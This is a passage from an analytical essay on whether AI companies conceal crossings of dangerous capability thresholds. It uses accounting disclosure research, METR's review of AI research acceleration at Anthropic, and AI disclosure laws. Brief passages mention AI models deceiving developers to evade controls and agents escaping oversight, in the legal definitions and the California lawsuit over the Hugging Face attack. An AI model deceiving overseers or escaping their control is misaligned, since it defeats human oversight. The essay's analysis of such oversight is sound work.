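Companies can stay inside a limit without cheating. Vishay Intertechnology, an electronics manufacturer, told investors it could delay spending to stay within its covenants. Delaying spending leaves a company with more cash, which is partly what the lender wanted. Lenders also sometimes loosen a limit before the borrower breaches it, though the paper finds that this was not a main reason for the difference between the true and estimated breaches.

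An AI company whose model is close to a dangerous capability threshold could train the model to be less capable in that area, or it could test the model less thoroughly. Either would keep the recorded result below the threshold, but only the first would make the model less dangerous.

#### Breaches that never happened

The 2024 paper also contains a warning for outsiders who try to catch companies hiding a crossing. The database estimates showed a breach in 19.5% of cases, but the true figure was 1.1%. About 96 of every 100 estimated breaches had not happened. For one common covenant, the estimates were wrong mainly because contracts let borrowers count unused credit as an asset, which the database couldn't show.

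These false alarms had misled earlier researchers, who saw that companies disclosed only about 10% of their estimated breaches and concluded that lenders had let the other 90% pass. When the 2024 paper repeated the analysis with true ratios, it found that companies had disclosed about 94% of their breaches. Most of the breaches that had seemed undisclosed never occurred. The sample contains only companies that published their ratios, so other companies may be less open.

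Someone who uses a public test to argue that an AI company has hidden that it crossed a threshold could make the same mistake, because the test may not measure what the threshold describes.

### Profits just above zero

Managers would rather report a small profit than a small loss, even though no contract requires a company to make a profit. Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, found unusually few companies with small losses and unusually many with small profits. They concluded that some companies adjust their reported earnings to avoid showing a loss.

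Invented numbers show how this reasoning works. Suppose the overall pattern of profits suggests that 45 companies should have a small loss and 45 a small profit, but 30 report a loss and 60 a profit. About 15 companies seem to have moved from a small loss to a small profit. One in four of the small profits would really be a loss, but nobody could tell which ones from these counts.

The gap could also come from how researchers prepare the data. Durtschi and Easton (2005), in *Earnings Management?*, show that it depends on which companies researchers include and on the common practice of dividing earnings by a measure such as share price. Suppose one company loses 1 cent per share and another earns 1 cent. If the first company's shares trade at $2 and the second's at $10, the loss is 0.5% of the share price and the profit is only 0.1%. Dividing by share price has put the loss further from zero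 than the profit, so there appear to be fewer small losses even though nobody has manipulated anything. Durtschi and Easton (2009), in a second paper also called *Earnings Management?*, give further evidence that the gap probably has causes other than manipulation.

Other papers disagree and support Burgstahler and Dichev. *The shapes of scaled earnings histograms are not due to scaling* examines earnings per share as companies reported them, without scaling them, and compares matched pairs of companies to avoid selection problems. *An alternative approach to detect earnings management* uses a new statistical test.

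The covenant evidence is more convincing than the evidence about profits. It shows a gap of about 50 to 1, which gets clearer when researchers use better data. If poor data had caused the gap, it should shrink instead.

### Which all-clears deserve trust?

The table shows how much an all-clear should reassure an outsider in the three settings where researchers estimated how often companies reported bad news. It assumes that the outsider initially puts the chance of bad news at 25% and that companies never report bad news they don't have.

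| What the company has to judge | Who can check the answer | Share of companies with bad news that reported it | Chance of bad news after an all-clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether goodwill has lost value | Hardly anyone | 31% | 19% |
| Whether its financial controls work | Outsiders, but often only after a restatement | 32% | 18% |
| Whether it has breached a covenant | The lender | 94% | 2% |

A company's statement that it has not breached a loan covenant is far more reassuring than one about goodwill or financial controls, because the contract defines the ratio and someone with money at stake can check it. Goodwill and financial controls leave more to judgement, and auditors had approved the companies' accounts in those cases too. A threshold that depends on whether a model gives "meaningful" help with a biological weapon is more like goodwill. A cyber threshold is closer to a covenant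 if the company publishes a test that others can repeat.

A company also has more to gain from shading its judgement when its model is near a threshold, as Anthropic's were for automated research in 2026, because a small shift in its assumptions can change the answer. It gains nothing by doing so when the model is far below the threshold. This is another reason to distrust a company's claim that its model is below a threshold when the claim comes without test results.

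Companies have even less reason to be candid if admitting a fault brings more punishment than mistakenly reporting none, as seems to have happened with internal controls. An AI company would face all three problems if it had to make a close call on a vague threshold and could expect lawsuits or government restrictions for saying it had crossed it.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Companies measure profits in dollars and compliance with loan covenants in financial ratios, so researchers can put thousands of results on one scale and look for a gap around the threshold. AI companies use different tests and thresholds, and often change both. Even if several reported results just below their thresholds, nobody could tell whether those results were equally close.

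There are also too few AI companies for this kind of statistical test. In the invented example, 60 of the 90 companies near zero reported a profit. If each company were equally likely to fall on either side, 60 or more would report a profit about once in a thousand times. With only six companies, the same two-thirds share or more would land on the safe side by chance about 34% of the time.

A borrower needs the lender's agreement to change a limit in a loan covenant, but an AI company can revise its own capability threshold. The company may therefore not need to distort a test result to stay below the threshold.

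The biggest difference is that companies regularly correct their accounts. Mayer Brown's *CAQ report on financial statement restatement trends* counts 5,793 American restatements from 2013 to 2022, of which 1,352 corrected serious errors. Rice and Weber could measure false all-clears only because companies had later published such corrections. AI companies don't routinely do this, and a company that has replaced a model has little reason to check whether its old all-clear was right. If companies retested their older models with newer methods and published the results, researchers could begin to estimate how often an all-clear is wrong.

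## What did outsiders find when they checked an undeclared threshold?

Accounting researchers can count false all-clears by using published corrections. AI companies don't publish such corrections, but outsiders can sometimes check an all-clear directly. The best-documented check concerns Anthropic's threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that it was below this threshold. On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic had been almost exactly at the threshold, according to the company's private figures. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold.

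### What counts as doubling the pace

Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects two years' worth of progress in one year. According to Zinner, Anthropic compares its pace both with what it would expect if AI contributed little to research and with the fastest progress it has sustained without such help. Zinner adds that automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

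The choice of baseline can decide the answer. Suppose a company's models usually gained 10 points a year on an ability index, gained 12 a year during one good stretch, and now gain 19. Progress is now 1.9 times as fast as the earlier usual rate, but only about 1.6 times as fast as during the good stretch.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress also takes far more than doubling researchers' productivity. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training. Suppose each has been contributing one unit of progress a year. If computing power grows no faster than before, it still contributes one unit, so doubling the total from two units to four requires three units from algorithms, three times the old rate. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, so in Cotra's simple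 model they would have to work about nine times as fast to triple the rate of algorithmic progress. Under milder assumptions, they would have to work about four times as fast.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an informal poll from October in which Anthropic's staff said, on average, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the poll as very loose evidence, but even if the staff were right, the company's models might be improving only about twice as fast.

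### A weak case in February

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

A survey of 16 people can easily miss a minority view. If one in six of Anthropic's researchers had thought the model could automate their work, a random sample of that size would still have had about a 5% chance of including none of them. METR also criticised how Anthropic framed the questions and found that it had counted one missing answer as a "no". A more basic objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

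METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only had the report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. METR was therefore itself drawing an inference from silence. That is reasonable for a model that many people have used, because somebody would probably have noticed such automation, but it would not work for a model that only Anthropic's staff could use.

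### Less than two, or almost two?

Anthropic's next Risk Report came out on 14 August and covered models up to 15 July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that AI was by then writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its products and systems. Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. By that account, it had not reached the threshold, though it acknowledged growing uncertainty.

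METR also read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less sure. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators, which are meant to show a change early, implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

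In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

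Calculating 1.97 is consistent with leaning against a crossing, because the figure came from a single indicator and was below 2, and Anthropic suspected that its own central estimate was too high.

Grossman's buyers take "at least six" apples to mean exactly six. A reader who treated "less than a factor of 2" the same way would have guessed that the true figure was just under 2, which is very close to what METR calculated.

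### What Anthropic told investors

While METR did its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains the prospectus for investors, is dated 26 October, and Anthropic amended it twice in the next fifteen days.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What the public could learn about the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes its Risk Report | AI is speeding up research, but by less than a factor of 2 |
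| 26 October | Anthropic files its prospectus | Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | Anthropic files the first amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and it has noticed an acceleration late before |
| 5 November | METR publishes two reports | A crossing by July is plausible, and by October progress was about twice as fast as before |
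| 9 November | Date of the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic does not think this model meets the threshold, but is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic files the second amendment | Anthropic has met the threshold |

In the second amendment, Anthropic based its finding on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. It also removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

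The last two statements can both be true because Anthropic was assessing one model on 9 November and the likely course of its research on 10 November. A list of declared crossings would have to show "no" for Claude Mythos 5.2 and "yes" for the company.

Anthropic made this declaration where few people would look for it. Two days later, Zinner checked the company's newsroom and policy page and found no separate announcement. The latest dated entry on the policy page was still the August Risk Report. Anyone who followed only Anthropic's safety publications would have thought it had not declared a crossing.

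### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's second report of 5 November covered a later period than the August Risk Report and drew on much more evidence. METR had staff inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing roughly the work of two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual information requests.

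METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The team was not unanimous, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Treating that interval as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the true figure was above 2.

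Even that interval understates the uncertainty, because it covers only errors in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

The comparison period also raises doubt. Anthropic seems to have progressed relatively slowly for a while before late 2025, which would make the later speed-up look larger. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate dropped to 1.4. METR suggested that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models may be less tuned to these tests than other companies' models.

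METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a cause of the speed-up. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest. By October 2026, however, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If that is roughly right, Anthropic met the condition that automation should plausibly explain a substantial part of any doubling, and the main dispute is whether the pace had doubled.

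Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. This is consistent with the majority view that Anthropic probably hadn't crossed it by July, because Cotra was writing in November about progress up to October.

### Progress the public could not see

Outsiders who track AI progress through released models would have had trouble detecting this acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger called thezvi in earlier sections, points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared and no lasting change in pace. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models makes a lasting change look more likely and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

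Anthropic had disclosed one unreleased model, Model 2, in August. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that it was more capable than Claude Mythos 5, then the company's best released model. The Next Web adds that Anthropic had no plans to release it. Anthropic told METR when most employees could first use its unreleased models, so METR could place them on the same timeline as released ones.

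The faster a company progresses, the more it hides by keeping a model internal. If only staff use a model for three months and the pace of progress has doubled, the public falls behind by what used to be six months of progress.

METR's findings surprised some people who follow the subject closely. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply AI alone was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had put the chance of at least that much acceleration by November below 4%. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and argues that people inside the companies had been warning for some time that AI was speeding up their research.

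The forecasters' error came partly from their model of how research works, so it doesn't directly measure how people interpreted Anthropic's statements. But it suggests that "less than a factor of 2" had not led specialists to expect a figure close to 2.

### The evidence that Anthropic removed

Readers cannot check METR's conclusion. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still say where a redaction mattered to its conclusions. It published a table of what it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of research bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models.

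Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, its Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. Brinsa reports that McCandlish argued the details were commercially sensitive.

That is a credible reason. It resembles the case Verrecchia found most compelling, in which a firm stays silent because competitors could use what it publishes. The problem is worse for this threshold than for most others, because the best evidence that a company has doubled its pace of progress is a description of how it did so. That description is exactly what a competitor would want, and what people worried about a race between companies would least want published. But a company that wanted to hide a crossing could conveniently give the same reason, and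 outsiders can't tell from a redacted page whether it is the real one.

METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasoning, and said that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", so its independence matters. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it for the work. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. As Bot Mutiny notes, METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion on that point.

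The redactions affect Anthropic's declaration as well as its earlier all-clear. Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, but METR could not describe Anthropic's forecasts for those models. Anthropic did not say which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging whether it declared too early or too late.

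METR has worked under stricter terms. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October. In this case, the reviewers with the deepest access also had to leave out the most. Anthropic made no redactions, but the reviewers had seen only the internal version of the report.

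### Was Anthropic hiding a crossing?

The strongest evidence of withholding is a sentence that Anthropic left out of its public report. Anthropic wrote in the private version that exceeding a factor of 2 seemed plausible, but the public learned this only when METR published its review twelve weeks later. Slow measurement can't explain why two versions of the same report differed. The need to protect secrets can't explain it either, because a competitor would learn almost nothing useful from knowing that crossing the threshold was plausible.

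Under Anthropic's older rule, such doubt might have forced the company to act. The current rule requires a positive finding, so Anthropic could give an all-clear despite serious doubts without breaking its policy.

Other facts make it less likely that Anthropic was trying to hide a crossing. It gave METR the private report and didn't redact the figures behind the 1.97, though it had the right to. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly named AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI as a leading concern and called on the industry to slow down. Anthropic also had less to lose from declaring a crossing than it once would have, since its current policy treats the strictest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry.

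Honest uncertainty is a better explanation for the all-clear itself. After months of access, METR still could not say whether the pace in October had doubled. Its estimates ranged from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic had to make a similar judgement about July with less data on its newest models, and a careful company could have concluded either that the threshold had been crossed or that it had not.

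Delay also mattered. Test scores reflect how fast a company was progressing when it did the research behind a model, so a change of pace appears in them only later. Anthropic's report covered the models it had by 15 July. The company published it 30 days later, and METR's review came out 113 days after 15 July. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old pace, it would have made more than seven months of progress at the old rate in those 113 days.

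The dates of the underlying evidence could help distinguish delay from withholding, but only some of them are public. Mowshowitz reports that in late September Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. The later estimates of 1.7 and 1.9 included newer models, so some of the evidence for a doubling was new by November. Nobody outside the company can date the forecasts it based its declaration on. On 2 November, three days before METR published, Anthropic began to say that a crossing might be imminent. It presumably already knew what METR had found, since it had the right to redact the text, so METR's work may have prompted the change.

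Anthropic probably did not conceal an established crossing, but it did conceal how close it thought the call was. That was nearly as important for someone deciding how worried to be in August, because "we may be above 2" calls for different precautions than "we are below 2", even if neither is a finding that the pace has doubled.

### Has anyone checked the other companies?

Outsiders do not appear to have published a comparable check of an undeclared threshold at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. In early December 2026, METR's website featured an assessment of research acceleration only for Anthropic.

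The nearest equivalent to such a check is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined the risk that AI agents working inside these companies might escape their developers' control. This risk overlaps with the dangers in the companies' frameworks, but METR was not testing whether any company had crossed a threshold without declaring it. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions a pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but evaluating one model could not show whether a whole company had doubled its pace of progress.

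One case is not enough to estimate how often all-clears leave out doubts like Anthropic's. This case is also unlikely to be typical, because Anthropic chose to let METR check. As DeMarzo and colleagues found for sellers who pick demanding tests, a company that volunteers for scrutiny is more likely to have good news, or at least to think it does. Companies that have not allowed such a check may therefore have more to hide than Anthropic did, though they may also have other reasons for refusing, such as stricter secrecy about their research.

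The threshold is also unusual. Anthropic continuously measures the pace of its own research because it needs to know how fast its models are improving, so METR had a large body of data to analyse. A reviewer checking an undeclared biological threshold might find no such data and have to run expensive trials.

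## Do disclosure laws and audits make silence more informative?

METR could examine Anthropic's research only because Anthropic agreed. Laws can require answers from unwilling companies, and California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed such laws. These laws make it harder for a company to stay silent about a model it has released, but do much less to prevent silence about models that only its own staff use. They also mostly let companies write their own thresholds.

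### What California requires

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, puts its strictest duties on "large frontier developers". AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines these as companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

Such a company must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it defines and assesses capability thresholds. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under the framework, including the results. Google's framework does not commit the company to publishing test results, but this law requires it to publish at least a summary for every new frontier model it releases.

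The company has to summarise only the assessments that its own framework calls for. If the framework has no threshold for some danger, as Anthropic's has none for cyberattack, the law doesn't add one. The law also defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them, so these duties don't cover a dangerous model trained with less. A state agency must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition.

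The law forbids "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a company is following its framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exemption therefore protects a company that honestly misjudged a close call, but not one that said its model was below the threshold when it knew otherwise.

The penalties are small, at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can seek them. Suppose a company could save $50 million by hiding that it had crossed a threshold, and had a 10% chance of being caught. The fine would have to exceed $500 million to make hiding it unprofitable. If the law deters such a company, it will mostly do so through the lawsuits and bad publicity that follow a violation.

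### What only officials learn

California's law gives the state, but not the public, information about internal models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. A company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

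Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. The definition covers deaths and injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Crossing a threshold doesn't count on its own. From 2027 the office will publish anonymised totals, so readers won't learn from them which company had an incident.

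The law also protects some whistleblowers. A company may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or their managers about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. If an employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, and must share the reports with directors and officers every quarter.

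These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who saw a worrying test result might have to rely on California's older whistleblower law. SB 53 also does not protect employees who go to a journalist, so a warning may reach the state but not the public.

Outsiders can still learn a little from what officials do. Suppose officials hear about 80% of the crossings by internal models and act visibly on a quarter of those, or 20% of all crossings. If they take no visible action, an outsider who had put the chance of a crossing at 25% should lower it only to about 21%.

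The federal government has been more secretive. In September 2026, a group of advocates complained in the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the government was keeping its new framework for reviewing frontier models confidential. The public couldn't see what companies had agreed to tell officials, let alone what the companies had told them.

### New York, Illinois and Europe

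The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026) credits SB 53 with inspiring similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law will require developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A shorter reporting deadline helps only once a company has noticed the incident.

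*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. Until then, none of the three states requires an outsider to check a company's claim that its models haven't crossed a dangerous capability threshold.

The EU's AI Act relies more on a regulator. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, asks companies to send the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a detailed report on each of their most capable models. They need to publish summaries only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million,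 whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, which is enough to affect its decision about whether to hide that a model has crossed a threshold. But the duties generally apply to models that a company puts on the European market, so a model that never leaves the company may not be covered.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed an accord with President Trump. They promised internal controls, outside assessments and oversight by an independent committee of each company's board. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce them.

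The companies later agreed that each would form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should help ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This requirement responds to incidents like the Hugging Face attack. An auditor could examine those controls thoroughly without asking whether a model had crossed a biological threshold.

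The auditors also have no deadline, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and none of the agreed dates is for publishing their findings. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor or what makes one independent. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls, or keep the biggest risks out of the audit. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the objection is sound. If readers don't know what an auditor examined, a favourable audit is only slightly better evidence than the company's own assurance of safety.

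### When is silence illegal?

American securities law has more developed rules on silence, because investors often sue companies for what they left out. The leading recent case is the Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024).

A Macquarie subsidiary stored high-sulphur fuel oil. In 2016, a United Nations agency adopted a rule that would sharply limit sulphur in ships' fuel from 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this oil was declining, and its share price fell 41%. An investor sued, arguing that regulations had required Macquarie to warn of known trends likely to affect its income.

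The investor relied on Rule 10b-5(b), the main American rule against misleading investors. It bans false statements and omissions that make a company's statements misleading. The Court unanimously held that the rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions. A half-truth is true as far as it goes but leaves out critical information. A pure omission is saying nothing in "circumstances that do not give any special significance to that silence". Even if another regulation required the company to disclose a fact, investors can't sue under this rule unless leaving it out made a statement misleading. The SEC can still punish the company for breaking the other regulation.

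The standard is stricter for a registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the document leaves out an important fact it was required to contain, even if nothing in it is misleading. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them.

Suppose an AI company knows that its newest model has crossed a cyber threshold, and that this matters to its share price. Here are three true sentences it might write:

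- "We test every new model for dangerous capabilities." This makes no claim about the results, so leaving them out is probably a pure omission. In an ordinary statement it would be safe from investors' lawsuits under Rule 10b-5(b). In a registration statement it would not be, if the rules required the company to disclose the crossing, for instance as a known trend likely to affect revenue.
- "Our automated tests did not show that the model had crossed the threshold." If human experts then showed that it had, this is a half-truth, and investors could challenge it in either kind of document.
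- "A future model may cross the threshold." Most readers would take this to mean that no current model has. It is therefore probably a half-truth too, though the company could argue that it was talking only about the future.

A company that wants to hide a threshold crossing is therefore safest saying as little as possible, except when it is selling shares to the public. This may help explain why Anthropic declared its research-automation crossing in its prospectus and not in its newsroom.

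The distinction also matters for Anthropic's August statement that the threshold had not been crossed, which resembles a half-truth because it left out the company's private doubts. But Anthropic could answer that most of the relevant researchers leaned toward that view, and SB 53 would excuse the statement if it was reasonable and made in good faith.

Securities law protects people who buy shares, so its disclosure rules cover only facts that matter to investors. A company might not have to disclose that its model had crossed a biological capability threshold if this threatened the public but hardly affected the company's profits.

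### Enforcement so far

The first public test of SB 53 came within weeks, in February 2026, when a watchdog called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore the law, by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog allegation it violated California’s new AI law* (2026). The dispute was partly about how clear the rules were, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release.

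The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but did not confirm an investigation. No finding or penalty over the release appears to have become public by early December. That is weak evidence of whether OpenAI broke the law, since the office may have looked into the complaint and dropped it, or may never have investigated it.

California moved faster after the Hugging Face attack. It announced a formal investigation in August and a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). It sued in mid-November. The heading of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

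California's lawsuit alleges, in part, that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) also reports that the state accuses the company of deceptive safety claims. The state would have had a harder case on this point if OpenAI had never described its oversight. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

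Private groups can't collect SB 53's penalties, so they have turned to other laws. In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Even if such suits fail, they could reveal what companies have kept quiet, because plaintiffs can often demand internal documents before a trial.

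All this enforcement followed either a public release or an attack on another company. Officials have not publicly penalised any company for failing to declare that an internal model had crossed a threshold, and it is unclear which American law would let them.

### Knowing, speaking and getting caught

In the disclosure models, a law can make silence more reassuring by raising the chance that a company knows it has crossed a threshold, the chance that it speaks if it knows, or the chance that somebody discovers what it withheld. A higher chance of discovery works mainly by making companies more willing to speak.

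| Measure | Chance that the company knows | Chance that it speaks | Chance that withholding comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's reports on new models | Little change, since the company chooses its tests | Higher for released models | Slightly higher, since it must keep unredacted versions for five years |
| SB 53's whistleblower rules | Slightly higher, since concerns reach directors | Higher if the company fears a report | Higher, but officials hear first |
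| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Higher if auditors look for missing tests | Higher | Higher |
| EU inspections | Higher when the Commission tests a model | Higher | Higher for models on the market |
| White House accord | Higher if the auditor's task includes capabilities | Little change | Depends on the auditor's access |
| Rules for selling shares | Little change | Higher around a share sale | Higher if investors sue |

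The chance that a company notices a crossing is multiplied by the chance that it declares one it has noticed, so raising only one of them has a limited effect. Suppose companies notice half of their crossings and declare half of those they notice. If a company makes no declaration, an outsider who put the chance of a crossing at 25% should lower it to 20%. If better testing raises the share they notice to 80%, the estimate falls to 17%. If a stronger duty to disclose instead raises the share they declare to 90%, it falls to 15%. With both changes, it falls to about 9%. SB 53 mostly affects whether companies declare the crossings they notice. Audits could improve both noticing and declaring, although auditors of American companies' financial controls often approved controls that later proved weak.

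A ban on misleading statements works differently, because it changes what companies with dangerous models do when they don't declare them. In the earlier example of all-clears that nobody can check, 60% of the companies whose models had crossed the threshold gave a false one, and full silence raised an outsider's estimate from 25% to 40%. If a ban makes half of those giving false all-clears stay silent instead, silence would raise the estimate to about 63%, and an all-clear would lower it to 10% instead of 18%.

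The ban could also discourage safe companies from giving an all-clear, since their lawyers may advise them to say nothing about catastrophic risk. If only 60% of safe companies gave an all-clear, instead of 90%, silence would raise the estimate only to 29%. SB 53 limits this problem for released models by requiring the company to publish its results. It doesn't require companies to publish results for internal models, so a safe company with a cautious lawyer and a company with something to hide would both stay silent about them.

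### Could stricter laws backfire?

The theory that mandatory disclosure discourages testing only partly applies to SB 53. A company breaks the law if it skips a test it promised in its framework. But the company writes its own framework and can promise fewer tests next time. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that the law basically asks a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

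The law may therefore affect how companies word their thresholds more than how they test their models. Before 2026, a company that broke a precise promise risked embarrassment. In California it now also risks a fine, which gives it a reason to replace a numerical limit with a phrase such as "meaningful help". An auditor can check whether a model scored above 75% on a test, but if the threshold is a matter of judgement, the auditor may be able to check only whether the company followed its own procedure.

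Anthropic did loosen its framework within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, and other companies had weakened theirs by July. The timing fits the objection, but it doesn't show that the law caused the changes. Anthropic blamed competition, and the companies' models were also getting close to thresholds that would have been burdensome to cross.

SB 53 makes such retreats easier to see. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. It doesn't need anyone's approval, though, and the law sets no minimum standard for a threshold. *Trust but Verify* argues that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure the government learns enough about serious incidents. Until the state can check companies' judgements itself, it will mostly be enforcing promises that companies can weaken.

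## How large should the change in belief be?

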